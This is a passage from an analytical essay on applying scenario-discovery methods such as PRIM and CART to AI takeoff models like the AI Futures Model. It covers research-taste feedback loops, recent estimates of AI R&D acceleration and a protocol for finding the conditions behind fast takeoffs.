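The type of statistical model also matters. With 800 runs, random forests and boosted trees gave average areas under the trajectory of 0.50 and 0.51, compared with 0.49 for tuned PRIM. Support vector machines, which fit a smooth boundary between the two classes, reached 0.46, no better than untuned PRIM. The advantage of boosted trees over tuned PRIM shrank from 0.055 with 200 runs to 0.021 with 800, as expected, because the error that REDS removes gets smaller as the number of runs grows.

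When a model's outcomes are random, giving PRIM predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can help. A prediction of 0.3 is more informative about a point than one run that happened to succeed. On the 20-factor test function, PRIM found better boxes from 400 points with predicted probabilities than from the 400 original runs. Arzamasov also switched a share of the labels at random in the grid simulation, and REDS kept its lead at every noise level tested except 50%, where the labels contain no information.

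REDS draws new points from the distribution of the inputs. That is easy in a simulation study, because the analyst chose the distribution, but harder with measured data. *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets* (Arzamasov, 2020) estimated the distribution from the data first, which improved the boxes in most cases. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) compared many methods of generating new points on 30 measured datasets, for trees, rule lists and PRIM. Most of the methods that earlier researchers had proposed for this purpose did not improve accuracy on average once the complexity of the rules was limited, but several borrowed from other fields did. An analyst whose inputs come from a statistical fit faces the same difficulty, so the savings above may not carry over.

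### A checklist before reporting a region

1. Score the region on fresh runs, with new random seeds if the model is random, and report the density with its interval. If there is time for only one check, it should be this one.
2. Repeat the search on new ensembles, or on random halves if simulations are expensive. Compare the limits as well as the names of the factors, and drop any factor that comes and goes.
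3. Shift the threshold for a case of interest slightly in both directions and recalculate the density of the same region on the fresh runs. If a 5% higher cost limit cuts the density from 0.75 to 0.30, most of the failures were near misses, and the description should mention that.
4. Run a second algorithm, such as CART after PRIM, and count the runs that fall in both regions as a share of those that fall in either. A low share means that the boundary depends on the method. A high share is weaker evidence than it looks if both algorithms used the same runs, because the same lucky cases can mislead both.

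## AI takeoff models that could supply the runs

Scenario discovery needs a model that the analyst can run again, because regions have to be scored on fresh runs. Published forecasts of takeoff are therefore not enough. The model also needs many inputs that the analyst can vary, runs that take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, and an output that measures takeoff speed. Some runs must produce a fast takeoff and others a slow one, or a search would have nothing to separate.

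Among the published models, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the best fit for scenario discovery. The project is a forecasting nonprofit known for its AI 2027 scenario. The model has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. One run takes about a second on the project's server, so 5,000 runs would take under an hour and a half. Each run gives dates for several milestones, and the time between two of them measures takeoff speed.

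### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows a leading AI project. Its main measure of capability is *effective compute*:

E = C × S

C is the computing power used for training. S is software efficiency, meaning how much more the project gets from each unit of computing power than it would with present-day methods. The same equations apply in all three stages, but different ones matter most in each.

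**Stage 1** ends with the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the project's entire coding staff. The modelers start from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They extend the trend to the horizon they think an automated coder would need and estimate how much effective compute would produce it. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, has put that horizon at around 130 years of human work. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the estimated amount of effective compute.

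**Stage 2** runs from the automated coder to the *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researcher in *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, AI already has good taste at the start, or its taste improves quickly.

**Stage 3** ends with *superintelligence*, which the model defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some runs the stage takes months. In others, self-improvement stalls and superintelligence arrives only once more computing power is available.

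Two equations drive software progress:

research effort = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

T is research taste, X is the rate at which the project completes experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. X depends on coding labor L and the computing power for experiments K, each adjusted for diminishing returns:

X = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

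Here w is a weight, and ρ is slightly negative (the median is −0.155). A negative ρ means that coding labor cannot fully substitute for computing power, so research speed would have a maximum even with unlimited coding labor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that maximum is 2 to 201 times the present speed.

Research taste is harder to quantify. The default settings assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The model extends this scale beyond the human range, up to a ceiling far above it. Without the ceiling, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher. The developers checked the scale against a survey with 12 responses, which covered only differences between human researchers.

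### The condition for the fastest takeoffs

The fastest takeoffs usually need a feedback loop in which better taste leads to better software, which improves taste again. To isolate this loop, suppose that AI has fully automated research and that coding labor and computing power then stay fixed. Research effort can now grow only through taste. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, it is proportional to S^m, so

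dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − β + m)

The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β). If m is greater than β, research judgment improves faster than ideas become harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating. The AI Futures Project calls this a *taste-only singularity*. If m is less than β, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

The project summarizes the condition with b, the time AI takes to double its speed-up of research divided by the time the previous doubling took:

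b = 2^(β/m − 1)

At the median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took 6 months, five doublings would take about 45 months. With a b of 0.7, roughly the median in the project's earlier AI 2027 model, the same five doublings would take about 17 months.

The published simulations include both cases, with b below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%. However quickly taste improves, b cannot fall below 0.5, a limitation the developers acknowledge.

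### Simulation results and sensitivity

For the Monte Carlo runs, each forecaster specifies a probability distribution for the uncertain parameters, and the computer draws a new set of values for every run. The table below shows the time from automated coder to superintelligence under Lifland's distributions. The last column shows Lifland's own view after allowing for things the model leaves out.

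| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model output | After Lifland's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland adjusted the figures upward mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A project with vast amounts of AI labor might also switch to research that needs less computing power. These reasons are sensible, but scenario discovery can use only the model's unadjusted output, because no set of input values corresponds to the adjustment.

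A taste-only singularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a short takeoff. It occurs in 38% of runs, while superintelligence follows within three years in 43%, so at least 5% of runs are that fast without it, probably mainly because computing power grows. At least 12% of runs have a taste-only singularity and still take more than a year.

In the published sensitivity analysis, the date of the automated coder depends heavily on three inputs: the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon an automated coder needs, and whether successive doublings get easier. METR points out that the last of these can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The time from automated coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs can stretch it beyond six and a half years, including the spread in taste among human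 researchers and how much research slows when there is less computing power for experiments.

The inputs that set the starting date also affect the length of takeoff, mostly indirectly. When a developer made later horizon doublings harder, the automated coder moved to January 2040 and superintelligence to March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, probably because the growth of computing power has slowed by then. A limit on either input might therefore describe a late start more than takeoff itself.

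Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, doubts the link between early and fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo argues that if automation comes late, so much computing power will have accumulated that takeoff could be extremely fast. Varying the model's inputs can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the model's structure.

The inputs to the Monte Carlo runs are also correlated, because the developers deliberately linked the parameters for improvement in coding to those for improvement in research taste. This is reasonable for a forecast, but for scenario discovery, an analyst with access to the code should sample the inputs independently and apply the forecasters' beliefs later as weights.

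A correction in January 2026 made takeoff slightly slower in the project's comparison with its AI 2027 model. The basic structure remained the same.

### Three other models

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) uses the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI that can do every task. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. The automated research raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute again. A central input is how much more effective compute it takes to automate 100% of tasks than to automate 20%.

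With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but the model's structure could still supply runs with updated inputs.

GATE, which the research organization Epoch AI released in 2025, takes a similar approach to training requirements. It also models the wider economy, where the returns from automation affect investment in computing power. Its median settings give human-level AI in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well what happens after AI research is fully automated. This is a serious drawback here because most of what people mean by takeoff happens in that period.

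Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model covers that period directly. They use it to examine whether AI that has taken over software research could set off a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress accelerates without more computing power. This depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden estimated r mainly from how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen.

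The counterpart of r in the AI Futures Model is m ÷ β, which is 0.79 at the median. The two models therefore use almost the same condition but estimate it from different evidence. The AI Futures Project prefers to measure research taste directly because it expects taste to drive most of any explosion. However, there is hardly any data on research taste, and more on the efficiency trends.

| Model | Main inputs | Main outputs | Main omissions |
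|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Time-horizon trend, growth in computing power and labor, research taste, difficulty of finding ideas | Dates of milestones, speed-up of research | Data as a separate bottleneck, automation of chip production and the wider economy |
| Full Takeoff Model | Training requirement, gap between 20% and 100% automation, growth in research inputs | Share of tasks automated over time | Research taste as a separate skill |
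| GATE | Training requirement, returns to research, economic parameters | Share of tasks automated, economic output | Research taste as a separate skill |
| Davidson and Houlden | Returns to software research, initial speed-up, distance to the limits of software | Pace of software progress after full automation | Growth in computing power, the years before full automation |

METR's simpler model has only 8 parameters, so its runs would be easier to search and the result easier to explain. However, its main output is the estimated date when AI will do 99% of AI research, around 2032. To measure takeoff speed, an analyst would have to define a second milestone.

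### What counts as fast

These models measure speed in different ways, and each would need its own rule for marking a run as fast.

| Measure of speed | Models | Possible rule for a fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks automated | Full Takeoff Model, GATE | Less than 3 years |
| Time between milestones | AI Futures Model | Superintelligence less than 1 year after the automated coder |
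| Change in doubling times | Davidson and Houlden, AI Futures Model | Each of the first five doublings shorter than the one before |

A three-year threshold means different things in the first two rows. Davidson measures from when AI can do 20% of tasks, possibly years before it can replace a coding staff, to when it can do all of them, which could be well before superintelligence. The second row measures from automated coder to superintelligence. Suppose AI reaches 20% of tasks in January 2027, becomes an automated coder in January 2030, reaches 100% of tasks in January 2031 and becomes superintelligent that July. Takeoff would last four years by the first measure and 18 months by the second, so it would count as fast only by the second.

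The third measure is about acceleration, which isn't the same as speed. Compare two invented runs:

| | First doubling | Value of b | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 12 months | 0.9 | 49 months |
| Run B | 2 months | 1.2 | 15 months |

Run A accelerates and run B slows down, but B achieves the same gain in less than a third of the time. A rule based on doubling times would mark only A, and a three-year limit would mark only B. Elapsed time matters more to a government that wants to know how long it would have to respond. The doubling-time rule suits a researcher studying whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

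An analyst who uses the acceleration rule should calculate the doubling times from the simulated path. In the AI Futures Model, b follows directly from a few inputs, so a search for runs with b below 1 would only return the formula. In the full simulation, growing computing power and limits on taste also affect the doubling times, so the analyst doesn't know in advance which inputs produce acceleration.

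The one-year and three-year thresholds are a convenient start for the time between milestones. Forecasters already give probabilities for both, and the corresponding base rates of 26% and 43% leave plenty of fast and slow runs to compare. The superhuman AI researcher is also worth trying as an earlier endpoint, because it doesn't depend on the developers' conversion from research ability to general ability, which they describe as very rough.

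Some runs may never reach one of the milestones. If a run reaches the automated coder but the simulation ends several years later without superintelligence, the analyst can safely mark it as not fast. A run that never reaches the automated coder has no takeoff to measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs never reach it, and 234 of the other 900 are fast. The base rate of fast takeoff is 23% if the analyst keeps those 100 runs and 26% if the analyst drops them. Dropping them is better, because otherwise the search would mix the conditions for a fast takeoff with the conditions for having a takeoff at all.

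### Evidence on how much AI speeds up research

One input to the AI Futures Model is how much AI currently speeds up coding, which helps set the model's curve for coding automation. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, AI made software research as a whole about 1.1 times as fast. Measurements from late 2026 suggest that this starting point needs revision, but they differ on how much.

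METR spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff members. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, gave an estimate of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

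Other ways of analysing the index gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR said that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that it's unclear how well results on tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work.

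Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. That analysis would have been especially useful for setting the limits on research speed in a takeoff model.

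The headline figure cannot go directly into the AI Futures Model because it measures overall progress, which includes growth in training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from this figure to the speed-up in labor. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration, so software progress must more than double, to perhaps 2.5 or 3 times its old rate. Software progress depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in software.

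In symbols, let a be the acceleration in overall progress, and let k be the growth rate of training compute divided by the old growth rate of software efficiency. Then

speed-up in software progress = a + (a − 1) × k

speed-up in labor = (speed-up in software progress)²

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a k between 0.5 and 1. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3, and the table applies the same formulas to those figures.

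| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Cotra widens the middle row to 4 to 9 times for labor, since AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but this only weakly supports Cotra's estimate because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The conversion is also sensitive to its inputs. In the table, moderate uncertainty about overall progress becomes roughly a tenfold range for labor.

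By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It found that AI was automating some components of the work but that humans remained involved.

Both companies' findings could be right. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating research, and AI can do a lot of the work without raising the overall pace if experiments are the bottleneck.

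For a new ensemble, I would be wrong to replace one fixed value with another.

The analyst should treat the present speed-up in overall progress as an uncertain factor, ranging from 1, which matches Google's finding, to about 3, the top of METR's range. Each value can then be converted into the labor speed-up that the model takes as input.

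## Searching for the conditions of fast takeoff

A literature search in December 2026 found no published analysis that applies PRIM or CART to a takeoff model. But several people have proposed using such methods in AI governance, and one researcher has done a similar analysis using algebra and random sampling.

*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), part of an online series on decisions under deep uncertainty, gave only a rough outline of a model that would simulate AI developers, regulators and the public as separate agents. Analysts would test policies across tens of thousands of futures and look for those in which the policies do badly. Drescher (2026) made a similar proposal in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* and named PRIM as a tool for isolating such futures. Drescher had seen no computational exploratory modeling in AI governance and invited others to build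 it, as open-source software or as a consultancy.

Two other projects work with many scenarios but no simulation. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, borrowed the principles of robust decision making. For each of four kinds of AI threat, they collected a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no features, then judged by hand which government capabilities each scenario would require. CFG, a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations. Its team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. The team had already decided not to make sudden takeoff a separate parameter, reasoning that it mostly raises the chance of misalignment. That may be right, but because the team made this choice beforehand, it could not have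 learned otherwise from a model run.

The closest existing work is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, AI can speed up research by taking over more research tasks (capability) or by getting more done per unit of computing power on tasks it already does (efficiency). Progress keeps accelerating, with computing power and staff fixed, only if two ratios are both above 1:

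efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research inputs

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research inputs)

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of six inputs and recorded whether each produced an explosion. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input distributions only span the published evidence.

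The two conditions form a box with coverage and density of 1, but this box came from a proof, not a search. A search would be more informative on the six raw inputs, where one box is easy to work out by hand. Research inputs grow by at most 1.15 a year in the draws (as a continuous rate, where 0.69 means doubling in a year), so any draw with efficiency growth above 1.15 meets the efficiency condition. The box defined by this limit has a density of 0.85, because efficiency growth doesn't affect the capability condition. If the published range for efficiency growth is a 95% interval, the box contains about 29% of draws, and its coverage is 0.85 × 0.29 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.50. PRIM could start with a limit like this and look for others that raise the density.

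### A two-parameter illustration

A smaller case shows what PRIM and CART would do with a takeoff model. It is an illustration to check by hand, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose software improves according to

dS/dt = R^a × S^(1 − b)

where S is the level of software, R is research effort, a is the return to research effort, and b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, effort grows in proportion to S, so

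dS/dt = S^(1 + a − b)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the same equation, with added constants, from a standard economic theory of how research produces growth. The percentage growth rate of S is S^(a − b), so growth accelerates when a is greater than b.

Let a and b each vary uniformly from 0 to 1. A run is a case of interest if growth accelerates. On a plot of b against a, these runs fill the triangle on one side of the diagonal, so the base rate is 0.50. The table gives the scores of boxes that trim both factors equally.

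| Lower limit on a | Upper limit on b | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The box with limits at 1/3 and 2/3 fills 4/9, or 8/18, of the square. b is greater than a in a triangular corner of the box with an area of 1/18. The remaining 7/18 contains the accelerating runs, so the density is 7/8 and the coverage is 7/18 ÷ 1/2 = 7/9. The last row shows the largest box that contains only accelerating runs.

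CART starts with an impurity of 0.500. Wherever it cuts a, the densities of the two parts differ by 0.50, so the best cut is the even one at 0.5, which gives parts with densities of 0.25 and 0.75 and lowers the impurity to 0.375. A cut on b at 0.5 does equally well. After the cut on a, CART cuts b at 0.68 where a is above 0.5 and at 0.32 where a is below 0.5, which forms a staircase. Together, the two leaves with low b have a coverage of 0.87 and a density of 0.87. Each further split adds another step. A single limit on a ratio, "a ÷ b is above 1", has a coverage of 1 and a density of 1.

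The range of b is debatable, because the theory limits a to at most 1 but allows b to be any positive number. If the analyst widens the range of b to run from 0 to 2, the base rate of fast runs halves to 0.25. This rate depends on the chosen range, so it is not a forecast. The box with limits at 1/3 and 2/3 still has a coverage of 0.78 and a density of 0.875.

The box keeps its scores because it limits b. The density of a box with only the limit "a is at least 1/3" would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. Stretching b's range also affects the search. CART would now cut first on b, at about 0.63, and a cut on a would no longer do as well. An analyst can trust the scores of a box that limits every disputed factor, but different ranges might have led to a different box.

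### Adding model choice and speed

The equation assumes that AI labor can easily substitute for the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends heavily on this assumption. The table lists their three conditions in terms of a and b, with labor and computing power weighted equally in the middle row.

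| How well labor replaces computing power | Condition for acceleration | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | a > b | 0.50 |
| Moderately | a ÷ 2 > b | 0.25 |
| Poorly | b < 0 | 0 |

The last condition means that ideas would have to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

An analyst can put all three versions in one ensemble, with a column that names the version. With equal numbers of runs from each, the overall base rate is 0.25. PRIM first removes the "poorly" category, which raises the density to 0.375. Keeping only "easily" and adding the limits at 1/3 and 2/3 gives a density of 0.875 and a coverage of 0.52. The description now includes an assumption about how research works, which helps a reader see what the two sides of an argument disagree about.

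Acceleration is still not speed. If software starts at a level of 1 and g is its initial growth rate, the time it takes to improve by a factor of M is

(1 − M^(b − a)) ÷ ((a − b) × g)

or ln M ÷ g when a equals b. Suppose a fast takeoff means a thousandfold improvement within three years.

| a − b | Longest initial doubling time that is still fast enough |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.7 months |
| 0 | 3.6 months |
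| 0.2 | 6.7 months |
| 0.5 | 12.9 months |

Marking runs by speed therefore brings in a third factor, the starting pace, which can partly make up for a weak feedback loop.

### A protocol for a full model

The AI Futures Model is the natural choice for this search. It runs in about a second, so the analyst doesn't need to approximate it with a statistical model, as Arzamasov proposed for slower simulations.

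1. Draw about 5,000 combinations of inputs independently from wide ranges, and draw a second ensemble with different ranges.
2. Mark a run as fast if superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder. Drop the runs that never reach the automated coder.
3. Add a few ratios that have a meaning in the model. The first should be m ÷ β, the speed at which research taste improves relative to the speed at which ideas get harder to find. Leave m and β themselves out of that search.
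4. Program several versions of the model and add a column for the version. One version might treat experiments as less of a bottleneck, and another might set a minimum time for training each new AI.
5. Run PRIM and CART, then repeat the searches with limits of two, three and five years.
6. Score the model's known formula, "m is greater than β", as if it were a box. Any region worth reporting has to beat it or add something to it.
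7. Score the chosen region on fresh runs, separately for each version. If possible, also score it on a version that the search never used.

Entirely different models are harder to combine, because most of the inputs to one have no counterpart in another. Versions of one model share inputs and milestones, so they are a better place to start.

The published results set upper limits on the formula's scores. The formula holds in 38% of runs, and takeoff takes less than a year in 26%, so its density for a one-year takeoff is at most 26/38, or 0.68. For a three-year takeoff, which occurs in 43% of runs, its coverage is at most 38/43, or 0.88. The formula therefore leaves a good deal unexplained, and two further searches could be used to look for the missing conditions.

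One search would use only the runs in which the formula fails, to find what the fast ones have in common. The other would use only the runs in which it holds, to find the conditions behind the slow ones. Those conditions might interest anyone who wants to slow a takeoff.

### Objections

In the two-parameter case, a box only restates the equations, because the exponent already gives the answer and the search returns a worse version of it. Tadepalli's two conditions also came from algebra. A full simulation is different because growing computing power, the ceiling on research taste and the starting pace all affect how long takeoff lasts, and no known formula combines them. A box would still describe only the model, but it could show which inputs have to coincide for a takeoff of less than a year, which even the people who wrote the equations may not know. Scoring both on a given model tests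 whether the box does better than the formula from the two-parameter case.

The ranges are guesses, and some are very wide. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth. Three of them, from inference prices, language-model training and computer vision, are 1.17, 0.99 and 0.92 a year. The fourth is only 0.09 a year, because it comes from a study that traced most of the gain it measured to changes whose benefit depends on scale, and Tadepalli excluded that part. Dividing these rates by the growth in research inputs, 0.86 a year, gives efficiency returns of 1.07 to 1.36 for the first three and 0.10 for the fourth. Ranges also go out of date quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a rate of 2.3 a year, already near the top of Tadepalli's range of 1.57 to 2.36.

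Repeating the search with other ranges shows which limits still appear, but it doesn't help if the true value lies outside every range the analyst tried.

A harder problem is that all the models might leave out the same factor, because comparing models can only expose omissions that they don't all share. For example, Tadepalli's model has no computing power for experiments and no AI with better research taste than the best humans, while the AI Futures Model has both. At its median settings, the AI Futures Model treats labor as a poor substitute for computing power, so by Whitfill and Wu's condition it should not produce an explosion. It still produces one in 38% of runs because better taste makes each experiment more valuable, an effect that their condition leaves out.

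Scenario discovery can't expose a gap shared by all the models it searches. Ord thinks the usual equations have such a gap because they treat feedback as continuous. In practice, an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help, and Ord calls the length of this loop the *generation time*. Suppose each loop doubles the level of software, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. Ten loops then take 39 months. If no loop can take less than 4 months, they take 54 months. The first four loops are identical in both cases, so the first two and a half years of data couldn't distinguish them. Ord similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equations, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

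No search algorithm can find a factor that the model leaves out, but once somebody has identified the factor, the analyst can add it. For example, adding a minimum generation time would require one extra input, and the search would show whether that input matters within the range people think plausible.

The last objection is that nobody can observe the inputs. Nobody can measure a or b separately, since software has no natural unit. Their ratio is another matter. In a period when software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the first equation of the illustration implies that

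a ÷ b = growth in software ÷ growth in research effort

and both growth rates are measurable, at least roughly. Tadepalli makes the same point about efficiency returns and capability returns. Ratios are therefore worth including for a reason besides the slanted boundary: a box with separate limits on a and b might score well and still be useless to anyone trying to monitor it.

The measurements are still poor. Tadepalli's 95% interval for efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. If the true value were 1.5, an estimate with that much spread would fall below 1 about 18% of the time. AI companies also own much of the data. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, which would be easier to check than most claims about research speed.

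### What sensitivity analysis already provides

Sensitivity analysis is the usual way to find out which inputs matter. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for people independent of the AI companies to carry out open sensitivity analyses of influential takeoff models. Is scenario discovery needed as well?

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. In the illustration, if a run starts with a at 0.3 and b at 0.8, raising a to 0.7 and lowering b to 0.4 together produces acceleration, but making only one of those changes doesn't.

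Tadepalli used a better kind, *Sobol indices*, which vary all the inputs together. An input's first-order index is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew that input's exact value. For whether an explosion occurs, the index is 0.45 for efficiency growth, 0.11 for growth in research inputs, and 0.02 or less for each of the other four inputs. Knowing efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the variance, and knowing the other five inputs without it would remove 24%, so the remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs.

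Sensitivity indices help decide what to measure next, and a box can't replace them for that. But an index gives neither a threshold nor a direction. In the illustration, a and b each have an index of 1/3, and the remaining third depends on their combination. These numbers don't show that a has to be high and b low, or how high and how low. The indices also depend on the input ranges. When b runs from 0 to 2, the index for a falls to 0.11 and the index for b rises to 0.56, but the scores of the box with limits at 1/3 and 2/3 don't change.

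The two methods can use the same runs, so there is little reason to choose only one. Tadepalli has published the code, and anyone could label the 200,000 draws and run PRIM on them. The result would probably be modest, since the exact condition is already known, but it would show how well a few simple limits on the raw inputs can approximate that condition.

### Findings that could serve as a warning

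Every takeoff model already implies that takeoff is fast when AI research feeds on itself strongly enough, so a new finding would have to go beyond that. The best candidates are conditions under which takeoff is fast without a self-sustaining loop or slow despite one. Such a finding would be more convincing if it held in several versions of the model and at several thresholds.

For a condition to be usable as a warning, people must also be able to observe it before takeoff is under way. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. One of the triggers they propose for revising long-timeline assumptions is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They don't estimate how often such a trigger would be right, but a takeoff model could help estimate this.

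In each run, the analyst would record when the trigger fires and other quantities that outsiders could measure at that date, such as the latest doubling time of software efficiency. A separate search would then use these early readings instead of the raw inputs. As discussed earlier, leaving derived outputs among the inputs can make a box look like an explanation when it isn't one. They are acceptable here because the purpose is prediction, as long as the analyst takes every reading before the outcome is settled and doesn't present the result as a cause.

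Suppose 260 of 1,000 runs have a fast takeoff, and a trigger fires in 300 runs, including 180 of the fast ones. Its coverage is 180/260, or 0.69, and its density is 180/300, or 0.60, well above the base rate of 0.26. If it fires at least a year before superintelligence in only 90 of those 180 runs, its coverage with a year's notice is 90/260, or 0.35. A government that needs a year to prepare would then have too little warning, or none, in nearly two thirds of the fast takeoffs.
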